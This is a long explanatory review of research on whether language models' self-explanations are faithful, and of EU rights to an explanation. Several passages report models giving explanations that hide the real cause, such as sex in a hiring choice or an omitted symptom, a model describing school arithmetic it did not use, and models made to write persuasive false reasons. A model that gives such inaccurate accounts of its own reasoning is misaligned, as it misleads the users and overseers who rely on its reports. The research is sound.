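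Every predictor in these experiments was a language model, so the gains may differ for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar before-and-after experiment with human users and language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes that paper's findings as also positive.

### How useful explanations can hide a cause

These gains can be consistent with planted-cue tests in which some models' explanations mentioned the cue less than half the time, because the two kinds of test count different cases. A disclosure rate covers only answers that one chosen influence has changed, while the normalised gain averages over many small differences between profiles. Most of those differences are in ordinary details, such as cholesterol, that an explanation might well mention anyway.

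The bank's model could do well on average and still give the woman it refused a misleading explanation. In a hypothetical example, 100 refused applicants all receive the explanation "insufficient income". Ninety live in postcodes where the model decides mainly on income, and ten live in postcodes it always refuses. A tester changes a detail or two in each application and asks someone to predict the new recommendation.

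| | Ordinary postcodes (90) | Refused postcodes (10) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| With the explanation | 79 | 0 | 79 |

The normalised gain is 0.30, close to what the researchers measured for several leading models. But the explanation never mentions the postcode, and it leads to a wrong prediction for everyone the postcode affects.

Averages from real tests hide similar differences. Across 18 models, the normalised gain was 42.8 per cent on diabetes profiles but only 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one group or another. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4 per cent, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

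In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Each model answered each question only once, so the change could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of those predictions might have been wrong without the explanation too, so the figure probably overstates how often explanations misled the predictors. In the income dataset, such failures were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but were more common when the two differed in education. This is some evidence that models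 mostly have difficulty describing complicated judgments, and do not systematically hide embarrassing ones.

### Changing one concept at a time

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure each influence on a model's answer separately to find which reasons its explanation omits, something a failed prediction does not reveal. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 attempts. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and left everything else the same, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never sex.

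The full method has four steps:

1. A separate language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages or skills.
2. The separate model rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The concept's causal effect is how far the proportions of the answers shift. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the proportions stay the same.)
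4. The researchers calculate how often the model's explanations present that concept as a reason.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and the rates at which the explanations mention them. In a simplified version of the bank's case, the concepts might be salary, years in work and postcode. If only the postcode matters, their effects are 0, 0 and 1. If every explanation mentions only salary, the rates are 1, 0 and 0, and the score is −0.5. The score would be 0.5 if every explanation mentioned both salary and postcode, and 1 if every explanation mentioned only the postcode.

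| | Social-bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but each set had only 30 questions and the scores are very uncertain. GPT-4o's score on the social-bias questions, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. All three models are now old.

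One medical question described a young woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed, and asked for the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other concept in the question, but the model's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect. A doctor who checked the explanations against the patient's notes would have found nothing false in them.

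Matton and colleagues also found omissions unrelated to prejudice. When asked which of two volunteers was incompetent, a rich man or a low-income man, the GPT models usually declined to choose and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. When the question didn't mention the men's wealth, both models frequently picked one of them, although the evidence was no clearer. Safety training had probably taught the models to be careful with social groups, but their explanations didn't mention this.

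A high score does not rule out a serious omission. On the same question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which affected its answers. But the explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which affected the answers nearly as much.

The method assumes that a researcher can change one concept without changing the others, and that the separate model makes the change cleanly. But medical facts are often linked. A profile rewritten to raise a patient's age to 75 but leave her premenopausal would not describe a real patient, and a strange answer to it would reveal little about ordinary cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the method produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer profiles, which is one reason the paper uses real profiles instead. It also objects that changing one concept at a time misses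 factors that matter only in combination. If a model refuses applicants who have both a low salary and a certain postcode, raising the salary or changing the postcode would reverse the refusal, but neither test alone would show that the other condition was necessary.

### Comparing what drove the answer with what drove the explanation

Researchers can also use feature attribution to compare a model's answer with its explanation. They score how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. The two sets of scores disagree if, for example, "postcode" contributed most to a refusal but "salary" contributed most to an explanation about income.

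In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) ranked words by their importance to a model's answer and to its explanation, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did this for more than 85,000 answers by two small Llama models, with about five explanations for each answer. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical. On a set of common-sense questions, the larger model's average was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients, which calculates each word's contribution from the model's internal sensitivity to it. The correlation was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

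The comparison is only as reliable as the attribution scores, and different attribution methods can favour different explanations. LIME and integrated gradients gave the same explanation the highest consistency score in only about 20 per cent of cases. Admoni and colleagues describe the overall agreement between the methods as moderate, but choosing at random from five explanations would also produce 20 per cent agreement.

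Even reliable scores would show only that a word influenced the text of the explanation, not what the explanation claims about that word. If the bank's model wrote "the applicant's postcode played no part in this decision", the postcode might well be the most influential word for both the refusal and that sentence. The scores for the two would then agree closely even though the sentence was false.

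*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that tests of this general kind measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings. An explanation can pass such a test and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

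Researchers at Anthropic have compared an explanation with what happened inside the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the work for general readers. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features lead to others.

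Researchers can test whether a model used a suspected intermediate step by altering that step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that it used the intermediate step.

Researchers found that a model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. An estimate in the low to middle nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

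Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training, so the two didn't have to match. The sum is a clean example because nobody gains from the false account. The model had no planted cue to conceal, and the school method also gives 95.

Other explanations did match what the model did. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. But they found no sign of a calculation when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number.

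That last result is weaker than the others because, by Anthropic's account, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The missing calculation could have been in the part the method didn't capture. It also took a few hours of human effort to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words, so a bank could not check thousands of refusals this way. A handful of examples is also too few to estimate how often explanations are false.

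### Training models to give better accounts of themselves

If a model's explanations and computations differ because training never connected them, further training might bring them closer. Admoni and colleagues tried this with their attribution scores. For each question, they trained the model to prefer the explanation that agreed best with the answer over the one that agreed worst.

On the common-sense questions, the larger Llama model's average agreement, measured by LIME, rose from 0.182 to 0.206. Agreement for the worst explanation in each set of five rose from 0.050 to 0.079. The model's accuracy stayed about the same, and the improvement carried over to other sets of questions. Training the model to imitate the best explanations without showing it the worst ones reduced agreement by about 40 per cent.

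An agreement of 0.206 is still low, even though some of these improvements are large in percentage terms. With Qwen 2.5, a model from another family, the score for the worst explanations barely changed, going from 0.1083 to 0.1087. The gains also mostly disappeared when the researchers trained with one attribution method and measured with another. The models may have become better at satisfying a particular measure without becoming more faithful in general. Three people who rated a small sample of explanations found them about equally plausible before and after training (2.92 and 2.88 out of 3), so a reader would probably not have noticed a difference.

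Other researchers train models to describe their own workings. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) report that language models can describe complex internal processes behind their decisions and that they get better at this with training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites this and five other papers as evidence that training can help models describe internal information more accurately. It suggests that the skill may extend to everyday explanations, though this is still to be tested. Its own analysis of successive versions of one model, Olmo 3, indicates that faithfulness may increase during the later stages of ordinary training. This is in tension with *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, which attributes a related problem to alignment training.

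Developers could also reward a model when its explanations help a predictor anticipate its behavior. As with rewarding it for mentioning planted cues, the risk is that its explanations improve only for the kinds of changes tested in training.

### Why the scores disagree

A score on one of these tests can't be converted into a score on another, because an explanation that passes one test may fail a different one.

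| Test | What researchers vary | What counts as success | What success leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | A hint added to the question | The explanation discloses the hint | That it would disclose an influence nobody planted |
| Simulatability | Other questions or profiles | A reader predicts the model's answers better | That the stated reason produced the answer |
| Concept changes | One concept in the question | Explanations mention the concepts that have the largest effects | That no important cause is missing, alone or in combination |
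| Attribution agreement | Nothing, or small parts of the input, depending on the attribution method | The same words matter for the answer and the explanation | That the explanation's claims about those words are true |
| Internal tracing | Features inside the model | The steps described also occur inside the model | That the untraced computation, or another prompt, would match |

The addition example shows that different tests can give very different results for the same explanation. Someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, so the explanation would have high precision. But its normalised gain would be close to zero, because anyone who can add would make the same predictions without it. Internal tracing shows that the explanation is false. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of all the numbers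 inside a model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict anything.

Researchers also apply the tests to different texts. A reasoning trace can disclose more than the text a model writes for users but be less useful for predicting what the model does. In Young's planted-cue tests, reasoning traces mentioned the cue far more often than final answers did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped predictors more than the models' traces did. The traces were more than five times as long, so predictors may have struggled to find the reason that mattered.

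Comparisons between subject areas are no more stable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the lowest gains on moral dilemmas and calls this consistent with Matton and colleagues' results. But in Matton and colleagues' scores, all three models did better on questions about social bias than on medical ones. It is also unclear how scores vary with model size. Normalised gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among commercial ones, and GPT-3.5 outscored its more advanced successor in the concept tests.

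Some of this variation is probably real. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested several forms of self-explanation and found that faithfulness depended on the form, the model and the task. They concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. The later evidence of predictive gains does not overturn this advice, because explanations can improve predictions on average and still fail on a particular subject or for a particular group of people.

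A bank that wants to know whether it can send its model's reasons to applicants would therefore learn little from a published score for the same model. It would have to test its own decisions. For instance, it could take applications refused for "insufficient income", raise only the income to a level it would normally accept, and resubmit them.

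## Whether people can tell an accurate explanation from a convincing one

A bank can test its model by resubmitting altered applications, but a loan officer who reads "insufficient income" has only that explanation and the application to go on. Developers would lose customers over false explanations if readers like her could recognise them. If readers can't, wanting their systems to be accepted gives developers little reason to make the explanations true.

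Researchers have mostly tested whether people notice wrong answers, wrong facts or bad arguments. They have less often tested whether people notice unfaithful explanations, which may contain none of these errors.

### One at a time and side by side

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing whether people notice unfaithful explanations. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters who used AI assistants to choose headlines. Some responses gave no reason for the headline, some opened with a claim to have thought carefully, and others gave a reason. The researchers had told the language model to make up false reasons for some of that last group.

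Participants first rated each response by itself, on a five-point scale, for whether it made sense, whether it helped and whether they trusted the assistant. The type of response made no significant difference to any rating, and average trust was close to 4. When participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they placed the made-up reasons below the ordinary ones but above the bare claim to have thought carefully.

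Sharma and colleagues conclude that people are poor at catching deception when they see only one response, as chatbot users usually do. The rankings do not show that people can detect unfaithfulness when they can compare responses, because participants had no information about how the model had chosen a headline and could judge only the text. Several said that irrelevant information made them distrustful, and the made-up reasons may have seemed less relevant. The headlines could also differ between responses. The researchers also assumed that the ordinary reasons were faithful, though tests of self-explanations give little reason to think so.

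### Good arguments for wrong answers

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that people find language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. In all three, researchers told a model which answer to defend, so it was not explaining its own answer. The studies therefore show how plausible a false explanation can be, but not how often models produce one.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 common-sense questions and picked the most tempting wrong answer to each. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of, and the options included "control" and "trouble". The researchers counted "trouble" as wrong, and GPT-3.5's argument for it described the conflicts and challenges that governments face. Online workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, as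 1, 3 or 5, before and after they read an explanation.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | 0.10 |

All three rises are statistically significant, but two are tiny. The ratings in the first column, given before anyone had read an explanation, already differed by more than any explanation later changed them. Different workers may have used the scale differently, so GPT-4's lead is weak evidence that better models write more dangerous explanations.

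The workers also rated the factual accuracy of GPT-4's explanations, at an average of 4.68 out of 5. An argument for a wrong answer can consist almost entirely of true statements if it leaves out the ones that count against it. Another language model, used to check GPT-4's explanations for persuasive techniques, found selective evidence in 79 out of 100. A reader who checks every fact in such an explanation may become more confident in the wrong answer.

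Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, ran a cleaner experiment by holding the answer fixed and changing only the argument. They used 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. For each question, they took the right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom", the right answer, was that bedrooms are quiet and private, and the argument against was that many people share one.

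Participants gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns, shows how clearly participants separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Questions | Shown with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | Nothing | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| | Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
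| | Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| | Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
| General common sense | Nothing | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| | Argument for | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| | Argument against | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| | Both arguments | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap in perceived plausibility between right and wrong answers. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible, but they also made right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone bothers to argue that something obvious is plausible, readers infer that it is no more than plausible.

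The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, who may have been more willing to use the ends of the scale. That could explain some of the narrowing, but not the differences between arguments for and against. The result weakens the case for showing people both sides, which looked promising in the small experiment by Palod and colleagues. Participants in that experiment could not solve the problems on their own, whereas participants here already knew the answers, and the arguments mostly gave them reasons to doubt what they knew.

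### What readers do notice

Knowledge helped more in the third study that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people an AI system's answers to 40 multiple-choice questions. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Each came with an explanation by Meta's language model Llama 3.3, and the researchers discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what had decided their rating.

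In about 65 per cent of cases, participants named the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues had similarly found that people rated Theta's justifications equally highly whether its answer was right or wrong.

Fan and colleagues interpret their figures as showing that people who rely on the explanation cannot detect a wrong answer. But a participant who spots an error will probably say she relied on her own knowledge, so the comparison leaves out many of the people who noticed. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

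People noticed errors on easy questions, where they rated their trust at 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers more than right ones by 0.2, perhaps because a plausible mistake seems more natural than a correct answer that is unfamiliar. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in politics and history (3.71 against 5.00). People who ask an AI system for advice because they don't know the answer are in the same position as those who faced the hard questions.

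A reader who doesn't know the subject can sometimes still find a fault in an explanation, if the reason given does not support the conclusion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 Americans rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. An AI system then called each statement true or false, with or without a reason, and participants could change their rating. About half of the system's verdicts were wrong. The system defended one false headline, that the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", by describing a bus tour with another name. Even if the tour was real, that would not make the headline true.

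When the system called false headlines true without giving a reason, belief in them rose by 0.71 points, and giving a reason added another 0.32. But belief was 0.35 points lower when the reason did not logically support the verdict than when it did. (This is called an increase in one sentence of the paper, but the figure's sign and the rest of the text indicate a decrease.) For true headlines that the system called false, whether the reason supported the verdict had no significant effect. Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly harder to mislead. Participants who said they knew the topic well were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive reason.

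The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, is less well supported. Danry and colleagues measured how far each rating moved. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point when an honest system confirms it, but down three when a deceptive one denies it. Deceptive explanations may have produced larger changes only because they more often contradicted what people believed.

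Checking the logic would not help the loan officer tell whether the explanation is accurate. If a bank refuses people with insufficient income, then saying that an applicant's income was insufficient fully supports the decision to refuse her.

### Explanations drawn from the system's own calculation

The best evidence that true explanations can persuade people comes from restaurant recommendations. *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz, 2026) presents a system that predicts how a Yelp user would rate a restaurant. It draws on the ratings of connected users and similar restaurants, and gives each of these "neighbours" a weight. It can also break the weights down by feature, such as location or type of food. A language model then writes the explanation, but may mention only the neighbours and features that had the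 most influence, so the explanation's content is tied to the calculation behind the prediction.

In the study described in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multigraph Attention*, participants chose a restaurant type for their closest friend and saw a recommendation in one of five versions. One version gave no explanation. The others referred to similar restaurants, friends' tastes, three features selected with SHAP, or the neighbours and features that the recommender had used. All the explanations were 60 to 68 words long. The published version of the study reports that, among 1,363 participants, explanations drawn from the recommender led to higher perceived relevance and future interest than any other version. They also scored higher on trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction than the best of the other explanations.

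Participants could not look inside the recommender, so an explanation's link to the recommender's calculation could influence them only through the text. The texts also differed in other ways. The researchers' procedure generated several candidate explanations and chose among them by criteria that included trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction, which participants then rated. The SHAP scores came from a separate model trained only on restaurant attributes, which made that version a weak baseline. Leng and colleagues treat the results as a comparison of whole methods and do not attribute them to any single part.

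People may like a specific explanation whether or not it is faithful. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) compared generic and contextualised explanations of film recommendations in an experiment with 759 people. Contextualised explanations made participants more inclined to watch the film. In 30 follow-up interviews, people liked references to films they had seen but found too much detail redundant. The experiment did not compare true and false accounts of why a system had chosen a film, and it measured people's intention to watch rather than whether they did.

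Specificity probably does not explain the whole result for restaurants, because the rival explanations also referred to restaurants the person had liked. Accuracy may have helped indirectly, because a system that predicts tastes well has learned which features matter to people with similar tastes. A diner who reads about those features learns something she cares about, so the real reason for a recommendation is also an appealing one. At the bank, however, the real reason is the postcode, which is less appealing than income.

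Researchers could separate the effects of accuracy and specificity by showing two groups the same restaurant recommendation with equally detailed reasons. One group would read about the features that determined the recommendation, and the other about features the restaurant had but the system had not used. If both groups responded equally well, people would be rewarding detail and relevance, which a developer could supply without examining the model.

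### What a developer gains from the truth

Suppose two companies offer the bank equally accurate models. One has spent a year making sure that its model's explanations match the causes of its decisions, so the model sometimes writes "wrong postcode". The other has trained its model to write reasons that loan officers like. The second model will probably make the better impression in a demonstration. The bank's staff can compare the two, as participants did when they ranked headlines, but comparison makes strange-looking explanations stand out, including true ones like "wrong postcode".

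The first company would not get higher ratings from users for its work either, since Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that users' ratings were almost unrelated to how well explanations predict a model's answers. Replacing the human raters with language models might be worse. When Palta and colleagues gave 17 language models the same task as their human participants, arguments in favour of wrong answers raised the models' ratings about twice as much as people's. Easy changes of style can also raise trust. Fan and colleagues found that citations and statistics did so in most subjects, and that a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy.

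Making a system's explanations truthful can also make its predictions less accurate. The version of the restaurant system whose weights can be broken down by feature had a typical error of 1.21 stars in Ontario, compared with 1.13 for a version without this property. In Pennsylvania the figures were 1.25 and 1.22. Leng and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy modest. It may be for restaurants, but perhaps not for a bank that loses money on every bad prediction.

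The argument rests on ratings, beliefs and intentions from short experiments, none of which observed a company choosing a supplier. In the 2019 classifier study, people more often followed the version with more truthful explanations, but they didn't report trusting it more. A buyer can also check a model's reasons against the applications, as MIT Solve did, but a reason like "insufficient income" would pass that check.

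Some buyers may not want an accurate explanation either. Chan found that participants whose pay depended on loan repayment were more likely to avoid an explanation that could reveal unfair treatment. Loan applicants have the strongest interest in a faithful explanation, but they do not choose the bank's software.

### Judging an explanation by what the reader can do with it

Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation actionable if it helps people make informed decisions and take effective action. They want researchers to judge self-explanations by actionability as well as by plausibility and faithfulness, and they suggest three uses for these explanations.

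The first use is to translate feature attributions into plain language, which would include a check for omissions and additions. The second is to support a person's decision. For example, a model might list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor, who would evaluate the text as an argument rather than treat it as a report on the model. The third is to have several models argue for different positions so that a group considers more possibilities before it decides.

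Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring success by testing whether non-experts learn when to trust a system, when to overrule it and when to ask for human review. Researchers would compare accuracy, confidence, time and workload when people make decisions with and without the explanation. For group discussions, they would examine how varied the arguments were and whether the group settled on an answer too soon. The paper reports no experiments of its own on these uses.

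An explanation can look useful and still mislead. "Insufficient income" gives the woman a specific thing to change, but changing it would not get her the loan. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" and describe actionability as an addition to faithfulness. But they also call self-explanations "questionably faithful" and potentially highly actionable, and these positions are hard to reconcile for every use.

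An explanation can help a reader without accurately describing the model if the reader's action doesn't depend on how the model works. A doctor who reads that a patient's rash fits Lyme disease can examine the rash. If the point is true and relevant, it helps her, even if the model reached its diagnosis in some other way. Fok and Weld argue similarly for explanations that people can check. But an applicant who raises their income because of an explanation will succeed only if the model responds to income. Auditors who look for discrimination also need the real cause of a decision, yet Herrewijnen and colleagues list auditing and contesting automated decisions among the possible uses of self-explanations.

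Even where faithfulness matters less, the argument has to improve the decision. The explanations Ajwani and colleagues collected supported wrong answers with mostly accurate statements, and participants in Palta and colleagues' study separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly after reading arguments on both sides. A doctor may do better because she can order a test, but researchers would have to measure her decisions to find out, rather than ask her opinion of the explanation.

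## European rights to an explanation

When a bank refuses an applicant, she needs a reason she can act on, and European Union law may entitle her to one. In this section, acceptance means that the law permits a company to use an AI system to make decisions about people, and that the company can defend those decisions when someone challenges them.

Two EU laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

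### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if they have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, she can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

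Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide that information even if nobody asks.

Explaining a decision therefore does not make it lawful. A company that explained every automatic refusal perfectly would still break the law if it had none of the three grounds for making decisions automatically.

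In 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract. The agency then has to explain the score. Lenders often buy scores and make the decisions themselves, so an agency could otherwise argue that it only calculates scores, and the lender may not know how the agency reached them.

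The bank's case is less clear, because a loan officer decides after reading the model's recommendation. If she examines each application and sometimes overrules the model, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant may have no right to learn the model's logic under Article 15. If she always follows the recommendation, a court might well treat her part as a formality. Many cases will fall between these two. The screeners at MIT Solve, for instance, followed about three quarters of GPT-4's recommendations.

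### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a contract costing ten euros a month to a customer whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

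CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency went to court, arguing that it could withhold any further information to protect its trade secrets. It had told her only her score and that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused to because it thought the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling.

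CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value the formula had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

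The score and other information the agency had given CK showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay ten euros a month. The Viennese court saw clear signs that the information CK had received was false. If so, the agency's "equal weighting" explanation was unfaithful. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to explain, and whether CK had to be able to verify it.

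### What the Court found sufficient

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. The regulation mentions such a right only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves. The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". It reasoned that a person cannot effectively contest a decision, as Article 22 entitles her to do, unless she understands why the company made it.

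The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A convincing account of some other procedure would not meet this requirement, so the Court in effect requires a faithful explanation. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

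The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court ruled that sending the person a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because she could not follow either one. For a credit score, the Court suggested that the Viennese court might find it clear enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

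The GDPR requires such information to be in clear and plain language, with pictures or charts added where they help. This comes close to a legal requirement for natural-language explanations. But the duty falls on the company, whose employees can write the explanation, so the AI system does not have to be able to explain itself.

With invented details, an explanation to CK that would probably meet the ruling might read:

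> We used your age, your address and your record of paying phone bills to estimate how likely you are to pay. Your address counted most, because more people in your area have left bills unpaid. You scored 42, and the phone company requires 50. If your address were in an average area and nothing else changed, you would have scored 58 and received the contract. A different age would not have changed the result.

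This one, which resembles what CK received, would not:

> We calculated your score by an automated procedure that gives equal weighting to several items of socio-demographic data. On this basis, your credit standing was insufficient for the contract.

CK could not tell from the shorter text which data the agency had used or what would have led to a different decision. The longer one gives her several ways to object, such as showing that the agency had an old address for her or arguing that her neighbours' debts should not count against her.

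The longer text would meet the ruling only if it were true, which the agency could check by recalculating her score with a different address. A bank could check a language model's reasons the same way, by resubmitting altered applications. Feature attribution is less suited to this, because a high attribution score for "address" does not show the applicant which address would have changed the result.

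A true statement about what would have changed the result can still mislead. If a model rejects only applicants who have both a low salary and a certain postcode, a bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher salary would have changed the result. It would then be leaving out her postcode, which she would most want to contest. The duty to make clear which data the system used should prevent this, if someone enforces it.

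### Trade secrets and the truth of the explanation

The agency had argued that a full explanation would reveal its trade secrets. Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access to their data where this would compromise a company's secrets. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR, this should not result in a refusal to provide any information at all.

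This procedure protects companies too. A judge would see the agency's formula, but CK might never see it. The procedure also lets someone other than the company compare the explanation with the real calculation, which the explanation's recipient usually cannot do.

The Court did not give CK everything she would need to make that comparison herself. The Viennese court had pointed out that the right would be useless if companies could give false information. The Court of Justice answered that she could see the credit profile that had led to the refusal, and that the agency had to explain why its result differed from the one it had reported to her. She has a separate right to check that the data about her are correct. But the Court did not require the agency to hand over the comparison scores on the expert's list, or rule that every explanation must contain enough information for the person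 to verify it.

CK had an unusual advantage because the explanation contradicted the refusal. The reason "insufficient income" does not contradict anything the loan applicant knows, so she would have little reason to ask an authority to investigate. European law may require the bank to give her the true reason, but it largely relies on people to complain when they suspect a false one.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

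Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, as the loan officer does. Someone can use it if three conditions hold:

- An organisation has made a decision about her on the basis of the output of a high-risk AI system.
- The decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

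The affected person can then ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

The right covers high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the annex's areas, which include recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, law enforcement, migration and justice. Decisions in these areas are mostly ones that people might want to contest, like those for which members of the citizens' juries valued explanations. Medical devices are in a different annex, so a patient generally cannot use Article 86 to ask why a diagnostic system suggested a disease.

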